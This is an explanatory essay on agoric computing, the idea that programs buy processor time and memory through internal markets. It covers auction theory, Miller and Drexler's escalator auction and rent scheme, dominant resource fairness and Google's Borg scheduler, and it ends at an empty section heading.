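# Agoric Computing: Internal Markets for Allocating Resources Inside Computer Systems

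## Sharing out a computer's resources, and what prices and auctions do

Agoric computing is the proposal that programs buy processor time, memory and services from one another, at prices set by auction or negotiation, instead of receiving them from a central scheduler (one program that decides which task gets which resource and when). Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, took the name from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. Selling computer time inside an organisation is an older practice, in which people originally placed the bids.

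In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described a futures market in computer time at Harvard, in which users bid for future periods on a PDP-1. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, know of no earlier market for a computer's resources. Users paid in "yen", a virtual currency, which is money that a system's owner issues and that exists only inside that system. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2023), Sutherland recalled that essentially anyone who came in got a little access, and that more important projects got more yen and therefore more time. So someone still had to judge which work mattered when setting the budgets, and the bidding determined who used the machine at which hour.

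The PDP-1 ran around the clock, including holidays. Harvard had to report its use to the Air Force, and someone at the Air Force rang Sutherland to say that there was no need to falsify the records, since one shift a day would have been fine. This heavy use is weak evidence for the auction, because interactive computers were so rare in the 1960s that one would have been in demand under almost any rule. But bidding probably did help to fill the nights. Cotton (1973), in *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services*, observes that demand at computer centres is typically higher in the daytime and that a price which moves with demand can level out the peaks. Users with few yen could presumably still afford time at three in the morning. Cotton adds that Sutherland intended the bidding to allocate time efficiently, not to make a profit. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central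 Control* (2011), users learned over time how to bid.

The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also had internal money. According to a notice from 1970, every authorised user got an allowance of "whams", good only for display terminals, and "bams", good only for processor time. Users of such a system do not earn their money, so its owner has to decide how much they start with and how the money they spend gets back to them. AuYoung and colleagues, who ran two markets in virtual currency, point out that if money is too easy to get, everybody bids very high all the time and the allocation falls back on social convention.

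### What a queue leaves out

The usual alternative to prices and auctions is a scheduler. Lampson (1968), in *A Scheduling Philosophy for Multiprocessing Systems*, considers a mechanism for allocating processors an essential part of any computer system. A computer nearly always has more tasks than processors, so some program must choose which task runs next and for how long. Similar choices determine whose data stays in fast memory and whose goes to disk. In a cluster, the scheduler also picks the machine on which each task runs.

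The simplest rule is first come, first served, where each task runs to completion in order of arrival. If a ten-hour simulation arrives at 9:00 in the morning and a one-minute job arrives at 9:01, the short job waits until seven in the evening to start. Under a round-robin rule, each waiting task instead gets a short slice of processor time, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and then goes to the back of the line. The one-minute job now finishes in about two minutes, and the simulation ends one minute later than it would have. Round-robin needs no knowledge of either job, but it works less well under heavy load. AuYoung and colleagues explain that each user's share of the machine shrinks as more users arrive, while the overhead of switching between tasks stays the same or grows, until nobody gets useful work done.

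Neither rule takes urgency into account. First come, first served uses arrival time, and round robin uses only a task's place in the line. If the simulation feeds a report due at noon and the other job is a routine backup that could run any time this week, both rules schedule the two jobs as they would if the deadlines were swapped.

An obvious repair is to attach a priority to each task, and many schedulers have done so. But somebody has to supply the priorities. Cotton's objection to fixed priority rules is that they contain a hidden assumption about what each user's time is worth, and users differ in this. If users supply the priorities themselves, they have every reason to call their own work urgent. AuYoung and colleagues mention Maui, a scheduler with several priority queues, which had no automatic way to stop users from inflating their jobs' priority. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*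 describes how the problem spreads: users who exaggerate get more, and the honest ones then have a reason to exaggerate as well. An administrator can watch the system and adjust the weights by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and it gets harder with every added user. (In fairness to priorities, Cotton also notes that they are cheap to administer. For a small group of people who trust each other, that may settle the matter.)

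### One slice, three bidders

The cost of giving a slice of processor time to one program is an opportunity cost, the value of the slice's best alternative use. This cost is almost zero on an idle machine at four in the morning but may be high an hour before a deadline, even though the hardware and electricity are identical.

A single slice might be worth 9 to program A, 6 to program B and 2 to program C. The opportunity cost of running A is 6, because B is the best alternative, while the opportunity cost of running B is 9. A should therefore get the slice, but the auctioneer has to decide from the bids alone, without knowing any of the three values.

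In a first-price auction, each program submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If all three bid what the slice is worth to them, A wins, pays 9 and gains nothing. A bid of 6.01 would also have won, with a gain of 2.99. So A should bid below 9, and *Economic Models for Management of Resources in Grid Computing* gives bidders in such auctions the same advice. It is harder to decide how far below, because A cannot see the other bids. A lower bid increases A's gain if it wins but reduces its chance of winning. If A guesses badly and bids 5 while B bids 5.50, B wins, and the slice goes to a use worth 6 instead of one worth 9.

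Auction theory gives an exact answer if we assume enough. Suppose each program knows only that the slice is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each of its rivals. With three bidders, each program's best strategy is to bid two thirds of its own value, if the others do the same. The bids are then 6, 4 and 1.33, so A wins and pays 6.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. A can now bid 9, win, pay 6 and gain 3. The economist William Vickrey introduced this auction in 1961, so people also call it a Vickrey auction. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes it as a minimal reform of the first-price rule.

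| Program | Value of the slice | First-price bid | Second-price bid | Pays under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, none of the three programs can do better by bidding something other than what the slice is worth to it. Any bid by A above 6 has the same result, because A's own bid does not affect the price it pays. A bid below 6 loses the slice and the gain of 3. B and C could win only by bidding above 9, and would then pay 9 for a slice worth 6 to B and 2 to C. The same holds in general. Let $v$ be what the slice is worth to a program and $m$ the highest bid among its rivals. Winning yields $v - m$ and losing yields zero, so the program should want to win exactly when $v$ is greater than $m$. Bidding $v$ makes it win in exactly those cases, whatever the rivals do. Under the first-price rule,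 a truthful bid yields zero whether it wins or loses, so a program never has a positive reason to make one.

A pays 6 in both cases partly by luck. If the slice had been worth 8 to B, A would have paid 8 under the second-price rule and still 6 under the first. But under assumptions like these, the two rules bring in the same revenue on average. Vickrey also proved the earliest version of this result. The second-price rule is easier for bidders, because each needs to know only what the slice is worth to itself, whereas a first-price bidder also needs a model of its rivals. This matters a good deal if the bidders are simple programs and the auction recurs many times a second, as it would under the proposal in *Incentive Engineering* to auction each slice of processor time. If everyone bids truthfully, the winner under the second-price rule also pays exactly the opportunity cost of its winning.

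The guarantee of truthful bidding covers one auction taken alone, and AuYoung and colleagues warn that it does not automatically carry over to repeated auctions. If A's job can wait and the next slice is likely to sell for 1, A does better to bid low now and save its money. Bidders can also collude. If B agrees to bid 2, A pays 2. *Economic Models for Management of Resources in Grid Computing* points to the risk of a dishonest auctioneer, who could report a second bid of 8.90 that nobody made. This may be less serious inside a computer, where the owner can inspect the auctioneer's code.

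### Information and incentive

A price indicates how scarce a resource is and gives whoever pays it a reason to use less. These two functions are easily confused.

Prices can convey what resources are worth and discourage overuse, but a system may need only one of these functions. If programs have no interests of their own, report every value honestly and do whatever serves the owner, nobody needs to discipline them with charges. But a program that can either store a result or compute it again still has to compare the worth of memory with the worth of processor time, and a pair of up-to-date prices is a compact way to supply that comparison. If instead the scheduler has a perfect record of what every user needs, but users can seize as much of the machine as they like, the record is no help without something that makes excess use costly to the user, such as a charge.

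A price can also influence users effectively while misleading them about how scarce a resource is. Cotton describes computer centres that set their hourly charge by dividing a machine's yearly cost by its hours of use. If a machine costs 100,000 a year and runs for only 1,000 hours in its first year, the charge is 100 an hour. Some years later it runs for 5,000 hours, close to its limit, and the charge is 20. Users respond as the theory of incentives predicts, economising when the machine is mostly idle and using it freely when it is nearly full. This is why economists whom Cotton quotes insisted that prices are "a rationing device" and not a means of recovering cost.

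The same distinction appears in the older dispute over whether a socialist state could plan an economy. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Ludwig von Mises had stressed both the lack of incentives under socialism and the planners' lack of information, and Friedrich Hayek then argued that planners would fail for lack of information even if incentives were no problem. Hayek's version is more relevant to computing, because an owner who writes all the programs may be able to do without incentives but would still face any information problem that exists.

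Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but that no mind ever does. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing half idle or a ship about to sail with an empty hold, and this knowledge is held by the people on the spot. Statistics cannot convey it to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things whose small differences may affect the decision. The people on the spot must therefore decide, and they need very little information from elsewhere. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and that alone is enough to make thousands of users economise on it and turn to substitutes, without learning which of the two happened. Hayek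 says the argument depends heavily on change, because if conditions held still, a plan drawn up once would serve for a long time.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, had asked eight years earlier why, if prices do this so well, so much of a market economy consists of companies whose staff follow orders. A workman moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase's explanation is that using the price mechanism has a cost. Someone has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. This is most useful where the employer cannot say in advance what work will be needed, as is common with labour. A firm can still use prices internally. In one of Coase's examples,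 a department store may assign floor space to its sections by authority or let them bid for it, which is more or less what Sutherland later did with the PDP-1. How far command should extend therefore depends on comparative cost, which can differ from one resource to the next.

### Three ways to run the inside of a system

Hayek and Coase wrote about people, and applying either of them to programs takes further argument. Three positions have come out of the attempts.

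One view is that programs should own resources and trade them, because knowledge of what each task needs is spread across the programs and their authors, and no central program could collect it in time. A second is that a central scheduler should assign resources, because it has information about the whole system and avoids the overhead of bargaining. A third is that a planner should compute prices itself, without traders. It would get these shadow prices, each the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, by solving the allocation problem.

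Hayek's own essay partly supports the third position. He argues that even a single controlling mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical value to each scarce resource and keep using those values, because it could not rework the entire plan at every small change. If he is right, a large enough system needs something like prices whoever runs it, and the remaining disagreement is over whether it needs buyers and sellers to produce them.

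The disagreement is sharpest for a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Its centre, the part that holds its overall goals, might be able to read, copy and rewrite its other parts, which no employer or planning board can do with people. Would such a system still have a reason to run internal markets, and how much control would its centre give up by doing so?

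## The case for markets among programs: agoric open systems

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler made the fullest case for letting programs trade in three papers published in 1988. *Markets and Computation* presents the general argument, *Incentive Engineering* presents the algorithms, and *Comparative Ecology* compares markets with biological ecosystems. Miller and Drexler started from Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge and applied it to programmers and their code. They expected machines and networks to become so varied that no general rule for allocating them would fit well. They proposed that programmers build their local knowledge into their programs, which would act on it by buying and selling.

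Miller and Drexler had in mind open systems, in which software by many authors runs across many machines for owners with different goals. The market as a whole would typically have no goal. They call the participants objects. An object can be anything from a few lines of code to a running database, as long as its internals are private and it interacts with others by sending messages. They see "no moral argument for ensuring the freedom, dignity, and autonomy of simple programs", so the case for trade depends entirely on whether it leads programs to decisions that serve everyone else. They think one local rule would mostly achieve this: produce something only if it sells for more than its inputs cost. If prices reflect opportunity costs, a program that follows the rule adds value by the standards of the rest of the system, even if it has no information about that system.

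### Property rights for programs

In early software, subroutines often shared data, and one would change it in ways the others' programmers had not expected. Programmers responded with encapsulation, in which an object holds its own data and other code can only send it requests. Miller and Drexler regard this as a rediscovery of property rights. Just as a farmer can plan a crop because nobody else may plough the field, a programmer can reason about an object because no other code can alter its contents. By 1988 programming had decentralised control over data, but processor time and memory were still allocated centrally.

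A market needs encapsulation that withstands hostile code as well as mistakes. Otherwise one object could copy another's workings and stop paying for its services. The 1988 design therefore relies on capability security. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. Object A can get access to object B only if A's creator gave it access at the start, an object with access sent A a reference in a message, or A created B. A program without a reference to a payroll database cannot send it a message, so the database need not check who is calling. The protection must be in the lowest layer, because a secure language running on an insecure one protects its programs from each other but not from code underneath that bypasses its rules.

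Ownership then has to extend to resources. Under the round-robin rule, a program with one rival can raise its share of the processor from a half to ten elevenths by starting nine copies of itself. If programs own their time slices, the copies have to share the slices the original already had. An owner can also resell slices or package them differently. A program with a deadline might buy the right to a slice of a given length at some point within a given period. This should cost less than a slice at an exact moment, because it leaves the seller more freedom.

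Programs need a currency to pay each other. A single machine can run an official currency, but for payments between machines that distrust each other, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure method in 1988 except a bank, which is a third machine that both trust. They expected several local currencies with exchange rates between them.

Payment also has to reach every program that does part of the work, and *Incentive Engineering* handles this with expense accounts. When one object requests a service from another, the request includes access to an account, and the second object charges its processor time to that account. If the second object needs help from a third, it passes along access to the same account, so a user's budget can cover work done through any number of intermediaries. To limit the charge, a client can instead send a new account containing, for example, 50 units, but this may cut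 off a computation that was worth finishing.

Most objects are too simple to manage such things, so they would delegate them to business agents. In one example, a program asks an agent for a lookup table (a structure for finding entries by key), which has several possible designs that trade memory against speed. The agent can supply a trial version that records how the program uses it, and can switch designs later if the pattern of use changes or memory becomes more expensive relative to processor time. Objects would choose among competing agents by reputation. Avoiding objects with bad reputations does not work if they can easily take new names, so Miller and Drexler expect objects to seek out those with good reputations instead. A newcomer could post a bond that it forfeits if it fails to deliver.

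*Markets and Computation* cites laboratory auctions by the economist Vernon Smith as evidence that such simple traders could make a market work. People in these auctions traded abstract tokens without knowing any economic theory or each other's preferences, and prices quickly converged on the theoretical optimum. Spencer Star later got comparable efficiency from programs with simple decision rules. These results are decent evidence that trading itself takes little intelligence. But the experimenter in such studies tells each trader what a token is worth to it, whereas a program trading for computer resources would have to work out their value itself.

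### The escalator auction

In a sealed-bid auction for processor time, a process that bids 10 while the price stays at 12 cannot run, so it cannot find out that it should bid more. Miller and Drexler compare this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". An open auction with rising bids would be worse, because every bidder would need the processor to bid for it.

Their solution is to have the auction house raise the bids. They compare this to a building full of escalators moving at different speeds, where each process steps onto one at a height it chooses.

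1. A process submits an initial bid, a choice of escalator and access to an expense account, from which the auction house immediately takes the cost of handling the bid. The process then sleeps.
2. The house raises the bid at the escalator's rate. A bid that starts at $b_0$ and rises at rate $r$ stands at $b_0 + rt$ after a wait of $t$. One special escalator stands still, for fixed bids.
3. At the start of each time slice, the house runs the process with the highest current bid and charges it the second-highest.
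4. If the winner's account cannot cover its own bid, the house removes it without running it, and enters whatever money it has left as a fixed bid.

Suppose process P's bid has risen from zero at 2 per millisecond for 10 milliseconds, Q's bid is fixed at 15, and R's bid has risen from zero at 5 per millisecond for 2 milliseconds. The bids are 20, 15 and 10, so P runs and pays 15. Suppose also that each slice lasts 2 milliseconds and that, after running, P and R start again from zero at the same rates, while Q bids 15 again. The next few auctions then go like this:

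| Time (ms) | P's bid | Q's bid | R's bid | Runs | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 10 | P | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 20 | R | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 0 | Q | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 10 | Q | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | R | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 15 | 0 | P | 15 |

All three processes get two slices in this stretch. Q waits for the price to fall and pays 14 for its two, while each of the others pays 30. But if a fourth process kept bidding a fixed 18, Q would never run. A fixed bid suits work that is not worth doing above a certain price.

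Rising bids do better. If users cut back when time gets expensive, the price has a ceiling, and any bid that keeps rising will eventually reach it. If they don't cut back, the house must also cap initial bids. With a cap of 30, R's bid passes 30 within 6 milliseconds. After that, no new bid can enter above it, and if R is on the fastest escalator, no bid below can overtake it. Only a finite number of bids are already ahead, so R will eventually run.

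This second guarantee covers only the fastest escalator. If one-slice jobs joined R's escalator twice as fast as the processor could serve them, the oldest bid waiting there would rise by 2.5 per millisecond, and a new bid on P's escalator, which rises by only 2, could wait forever. The guarantee also ends when the process runs out of money.

By default, a process bids zero on the fastest escalator, and if every process does this, the auction reduces to round robin. A process's share of the machine is roughly its escalation rate divided by the price, so the effects of departing from the default are fairly predictable. With ten processes on an escalator that adds 2 per slice, the price settles near 20 and each process gets about a tenth of the time. If one of them moves to an escalator that adds 4, the price rises to about 22, and that process gets 18% of the time while the others get about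 9% each. The overhead is modest because the auction house only has to compare the top bid on each escalator.

The escalator fits the scheduling problem better than it fits the economic argument. The second-price charge is meant to encourage truthful bids, but a bid that has risen for 10 milliseconds reflects how long the process has waited, and a process on the default strategy will pay any price while its funds last. The paper acknowledges that its "initial market strategies" cannot respond to prices because they must complete ordinary computations reliably, and that the resulting prices make sense only if someone at a higher level is willing to delay or drop work that costs too much. Until programs can make those decisions, the escalator is a flexible priority scheme with payments.

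### Rent, eviction and the unused loop

Unlike processor time, memory is something a program needs to hold on to. In *Incentive Engineering*, landlords own the storage and rent it out by auction. A landlord fills requests from the highest bid down until one is too large for the remaining space, and that failed bid sets the rent for every tenant. No request may exceed about 1% of the total, so at most 100 kilobytes lie empty on a machine with 10 megabytes. Tenants pay in advance, and landlords evict those that cannot pay.

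Popular objects can cover their rent from fees for their services. An object that others rarely use but want to keep, such as a set of plans for dealing with an asteroid impact, charges a retainer fee to every object that holds a reference to it. An object to which nobody holds a reference earns neither kind of fee, so it runs out of money and the landlord evicts it. Eviction therefore serves as garbage collection, which reclaims memory that no running program can still reach.

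Ordinary garbage collectors have trouble with loops that cross machines. Suppose objects A, B and C sit on three different companies' machines. A refers to B, B to C, and C back to A, and nothing else refers to any of them. All three are garbage, but each machine can detect only that something elsewhere still refers to its object. One known remedy moves the objects onto a single machine, which can then detect the loop. But the companies may not trust each other, and moving an object to a rival's machine exposes its contents.

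Rent solves this without moving anything. If the three objects hold 30 units between them and each pays 1 unit of rent per period, they run out after ten periods, because retainer fees only move money around the loop. The three machines then evict them separately, without any of the companies having learned that a loop existed. This works only if nobody can create money. *Comparative Ecology* makes the more general point that a group of programs can gain funds only from a solvent program outside the group, so parasitic programs cannot keep themselves alive by paying each other.

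Keeping useful objects in memory is harder. If five clients refer to the same object, each benefits if the other four pay its retainer. Miller and Drexler propose treating a retainer as an investment. The object adds a surcharge to each use and pays it out as dividends to those who supported it earlier. This requires estimates of future use that clients have an incentive to report honestly. If an object still can't cover its rent, it alerts its clients, which may alert their own clients in turn until one of them pays. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that the payment may come too late to prevent eviction. Eviction is far less serious if the object is moved to disk instead of deleted.

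Once memory and processor time both have prices, a program can settle other questions by simple arithmetic. Should it store a result or compute it again each time? According to *Markets and Computation*, it should store the result when

$$\text{cost of storage per hour} < \text{requests per hour} \times \text{cost of recomputing}.$$

If recomputing a result costs 20 units and three requests for it arrive per hour, storing it is worth up to 60 units an hour. The program keeps the result at an hourly rent of 45 and drops it at 70. If the processor price then doubles, storage is worth up to 120 an hour, so the program should keep the result even at 70. This rule ignores the small cost of making the decision. As in Hayek's tin example, but on a smaller scale, nobody has to tell the program why memory became scarce.

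### Islands of central direction

Miller and Drexler want prices for only some interactions, and they apply Coase's explanation of firms to software. For small enough objects, the overhead of even simple accounting outweighs its savings, while for large enough ones it hardly matters. In between is a range where accounts help with planning but negotiation still takes too much overhead. They therefore propose grouping small objects into "firms" that run on command internally, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". For example, their rental scheme has substantially more overhead than an ordinary garbage collector, so a large program should rent its space as one tenant and use an ordinary collector inside.

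The papers leave competition to determine how large an object has to be, but they offer two ways to lower the threshold. *Incentive Engineering* suggests charging at random. A scheduler checks which small process is running at random moments, for example once every 100 milliseconds on average, and bills that process for the full 100 milliseconds. Each process then pays the right amount on average, and most runs involve no accounting. The other idea, which *Markets and Computation* credits to Terry Stanley, is to keep only rough statistics during the busy day and replay the work at night in simulation, with full accounting and daytime prices. The programs then use what they learn to make better choices the next day.

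Miller and Drexler argue that the overhead is worth accepting because doing roughly the right thing is better than doing something "blatantly wrong with polished efficiency". That is true, but they assume that a central scheduler would be blatantly wrong, which is the point in dispute.

Software can make theft impossible, whereas the law in human markets can only punish it. Other problems would remain at any scale. *Comparative Ecology* argues that fraud, economy-wide fluctuations, public goods and monopoly have no such simple solution, because recognising them requires understanding the whole system or every promise made in it. The paper recommends building markets without safeguards against booms or monopolies and watching what happens. Wei Dai later raised monopoly as an objection to internal markets.

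*Markets and Computation* gives three reasons why nobody had built an agoric open system by 1988. Better programming tools had let one person, or a small group who trusted each other, manage ever larger programs, so nobody urgently needed a way to cooperate without trust. Systems were small enough that accounting was not worth the overhead. The big research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned reputation instead of money.

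These explanations are plausible, but they would seem about as plausible if markets among programs were simply not worth the trouble. The paper's prediction that agoric systems would become desirable as computer systems and networks grew distinguishes the two possibilities.

Growth eventually produced at least one shared computer, Ethereum, whose users and operators distrust each other. Its independently owned machines jointly run programs and record the results in blocks, and users pay for the computation. Miller became chief scientist of Agoric, a company that works on such programs. In *Another simple Gas fee model*, Dan Finlay proposed the 1988 escalator for Ethereum's fees. A user would name a starting price, an increase per block and a ceiling. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) presented this as a counter-proposal to EIP-1559, in which a formula raises a base fee when recent blocks have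 been fuller than intended and lowers it when emptier.

Defenders of EIP-1559 objected that rising bids would make people wait, while their scheme would usually get a transaction into the next block. Finlay replied that during a long rush, urgent users would be stuck among less urgent ones until the base fee caught up, unless they started bidding against each other with tips. Ethereum adopted EIP-1559. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) explains that it replaced a first-price auction.

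This outcome is weak evidence about how well the escalator would work as a processor scheduler. Deribit Insights points out that winners under the Ethereum version would still have paid their own bids, not the second-highest. Ethereum's users are also awake and can raise their bids themselves, and its blocks can stretch to absorb a surge in demand, which a time slice cannot. Still, Ethereum has the separate owners and the distrust that the agoric argument requires, and it adopted a price set mostly by a formula.

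### One owner or many

Many of the mechanisms in the three papers exist because the participants belong to different people. Payment to authors is the clearest example. If a program contains five components that their owners sell by the copy, its price has to cover five licence fees, even for a customer who wants it for one afternoon. Charging per use avoids this, and *Markets and Computation* predicts that it will encourage people to write small reusable parts. An owner who has already written or bought all the code has no fees to pay and needs no banks or bonds. That owner can also deal with the unused loop by moving the three objects onto one machine, since nobody is there to steal their contents.

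The escalator's rising bids protect programs from starvation, but this protection does not require money. Pallickara's *CPU Scheduling* describes "aging", in which a scheduler gradually raises the priority of any process that has waited a long time, which acts as a rising bid without a payment. The escalator's second-price charge discourages bidders from exaggerating, so it is not needed for programs whose owner wrote them to report honestly.

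Budgets are also useful to a single owner, and they do not require an auction. Waldspurger and Weihl's *Lottery Scheduling* introduced a scheme in which programs hold tickets and the scheduler gives each time slice to the holder of a randomly drawn one, so a program with a tenth of the tickets gets about a tenth of the time. Groups of programs can have their own currencies, which keeps one group's inflation from affecting the others. *Tickets and Currencies Revisited* extends the scheme by letting applications exchange tickets through negotiating programs. *An Object-Oriented Framework for Modular Resource Management*, also by Waldspurger and Weihl, describes a rule similar to eviction for unpaid rent, which takes memory from whichever program has the fewest tickets per unit of memory it holds. All of this runs under one scheduler and keeps much of what Miller and Drexler wanted from ownership.

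Encapsulation and the caching rule apply unchanged to a system with one owner. Programmers adopted encapsulation to prevent mistakes, long before anyone worried about theft between objects. The caching rule needs prices for memory and processor time, but it works equally well if a planner computes them.

Miller and Drexler criticize Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone that assigned tasks to workstations through bidding without prices. In their example, a theorem prover and a fluid simulation compete for the faster of two machines. The prover gets it because it has priority, even though it would run almost as well on the slower one and the simulation badly needs the faster machine's special hardware.

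Suppose, for illustration, that the prover is worth 10 on the fast machine and 9 on the slow one, while the simulation is worth 8 and 1. Giving the prover priority yields 10 + 1 = 11, and the opposite assignment yields 9 + 8 = 17. If the fast machine costs between 1 and 7 more than the slow one, the prover does better on the slow machine and the simulation on the fast one, so their choices produce the better assignment. The gain doesn't depend on who owns the tasks, so a single owner has as much reason to want it. But a scheduler that knew the four numbers could find the same assignment directly. The argument therefore shows that a fixed ranking of tasks is too crude, but not whether the remedy has to involve trade.

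That depends on whether a scheduler could get the four numbers. Miller and Drexler claim that knowledge of trade-offs is scattered among thousands of programmers. This doesn't require the programmers to have conflicting goals, and it would apply within one large company. But where nobody has a reason to exaggerate, only the much narrower problem of collecting and updating the numbers remains. Miller and Drexler are more cautious about this case. They write that on a computer whose owner also owns all the software, the money just circulates, using up some processor time and "(one hopes) providing information that helps coordinate computational activities".

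Malone had argued that programmers can build traders that do not exploit each other. Miller and Drexler grant that this may be true of programs that one person or team writes, within what amounts to a single firm, but they make an exception for software that evolves. If programs are selected only for market success, selection will favour whatever earns money, including ways of cheating that nobody designed. The owner of such programs would face something close to conflicting interests among them, despite owning them all.

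## The case for a central scheduler

Most programs do not evolve under market selection, though. People write them for a purpose, and the owner of such programs can let one scheduler allocate everything by rule, which is simpler than running a market. The scheduler can measure how much memory a program uses, so it does not need a request from the program. It can put a job that needs mostly memory on the same machine as one that needs mostly processor time, without either job having to locate the other. Central scheduling also requires no negotiation or payments between programs.

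### Fair shares of several resources

Round robin divides a single resource equally, but tasks need several resources in different proportions. Suppose a machine has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. It isn't obvious what an equal division would be. Hadoop, a widely used system for running jobs on clusters, avoided the question by dividing machines into identical slots and sharing those out. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that this is inefficient when needs differ. In this example, each slot would need 3 processors and 4 GB to fit either kind of task, so the machine would run only three tasks at a time.

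Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed comparing users by the resource that each needs most. One of A's tasks takes a ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's takes a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. A user's dominant share is the fraction of its dominant resource that it holds. Whenever there is room for another task, the scheduler gives it to the user with the smallest dominant share:

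| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors in use | Memory in use (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 |

A ends up with three tasks and B with two, and each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. (Starting with B instead of A gives the same result.)

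If fractions of a task are useful, Parkes and colleagues have a formula for the share that everyone gets. Let $d_{ir}$ be the fraction of resource $r$ that one of user $i$'s tasks takes, divided by the fraction it takes of the user's dominant resource. The common dominant share is then

$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

For processors the sum is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and for memory it is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. Processors are the tighter constraint, so $x$ is 2/3.

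The rule charges nobody, and it still gives four guarantees, as long as users need resources in fixed proportions and can use fractions of a task:

- No user does worse than with an equal split. Half of this machine would run 2.25 of A's tasks or 1.5 of B's.
- No user would rather have another's allocation. A could run half a task on B's, and B could run one on A's.
- Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Here all nine processors are busy, and both users need processors.
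- No user can gain by misreporting what its tasks need.

The last guarantee is surprising because the second-price auction needed payments to get truthful bids. The slides for *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* compare the rule with a market on the same numbers. Each user starts with half of everything and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. If both are honest, A runs about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, and a processor costs 18 times as much as a gigabyte. If B falsely reports that its tasks need 2 GB each, memory becomes more expensive, A has to spend more of its budget on it, and a processor costs only 6 times as much as a gigabyte. Because B mainly wants processors, it now runs 1.8 tasks, while A falls to 3.6. Under dominant resource fairness, B runs two tasks whether or not it tells this lie.

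The market does use all of the memory, and it runs about 5.7 tasks in total, compared with 5 under dominant resource fairness. A lie would also move prices much less with thousands of traders than with two. But Metin (2025) reports that dominant resource fairness is the method that clusters have widely adopted.

The rule makes users honest about what a task needs but, like round robin, ignores what the task is worth. It can also reduce total output. Parkes and colleagues measure a user's benefit by how much of its dominant resource it can use, and they prove that with $m$ resources the total benefit can fall to roughly $1/m$ of the best possible. The same is true of every rule without payments that guarantees truthfulness, freedom from envy or at least an equal split. If only whole tasks count, no rule without payments can combine truthfulness with both the equal-split guarantee and a guarantee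 that no user could gain without another losing. Payments do help here, since the second-price auction for a single slice avoids these conflicts.

### Priorities, quotas and preemption

An owner often knows that some work matters more, and can write this into the scheduler's rules. Borg, which Google began using in 2005 to run its clusters, does this with priorities, quotas and preemption. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) report in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* that it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs from many thousands of applications. According to a 2017 summary of their paper, one logically central controller serves a typical group of about 10,000 machines, and it was still unclear whether the design would ever reach a practical limit. This is decent evidence that a central program can keep up with a large system, at least up to that size.

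Each job in Borg has a priority, which is a small whole number. Jobs that serve Google's users directly get high priorities, and batch work that can wait gets low ones. Each team has a quota of processor capacity, memory and disk at a given priority for a given period, and Borg rejects a new job if the quota is too small. If Borg admits the job but no machine has room, it can preempt lower-priority tasks, which means stopping them to free their resources. For example, if a cluster is full and a search service needs 50 more processors, Borg stops some batch tasks and runs the search tasks in their place. Production jobs cannot preempt each other, because otherwise one job could push out a second, which would push out a third, and so on.

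Verma and colleagues credit Borg's high utilisation partly to over-commitment. Tasks rarely use their full requests at the same time, so Borg can allocate more resources than a machine has. A scheduler can do this only if it monitors what many tasks actually use.

Quotas limit how much each team can run at high priority, which keeps teams from marking all their work as urgent. Someone has to set the quotas, and Google does this outside Borg, as part of planning how much hardware it needs. Teams buy their quota, and high-priority quota costs more. Advocates of markets can fairly point out that Google does use internal prices, but these apply to teams over months rather than to programs over milliseconds. Teams also tend to buy more quota than they need, and Google compensates by overselling it at low priority.

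A fixed quota wastes hardware whenever its holder has nothing to run, and the usual remedy is to lend the idle hardware to others. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, does this with its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Jobs from a shared queue run on idle capacity, and the scheduler preempts them when the quota's holder wants it back. Utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points.

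Spare capacity then needs its own sharing rule. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes two teams with the same priority and the same entitlements, one of which ran job after job while the other's job sat in the queue indefinitely. The remedy was to have the scheduler track recent use and give a team that has used a lot a smaller claim on spare capacity. This comes close to a price without requiring an auction, because a team that takes extra GPUs on Monday is further back in the line on Thursday.

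### From priorities to budgets at Ai2

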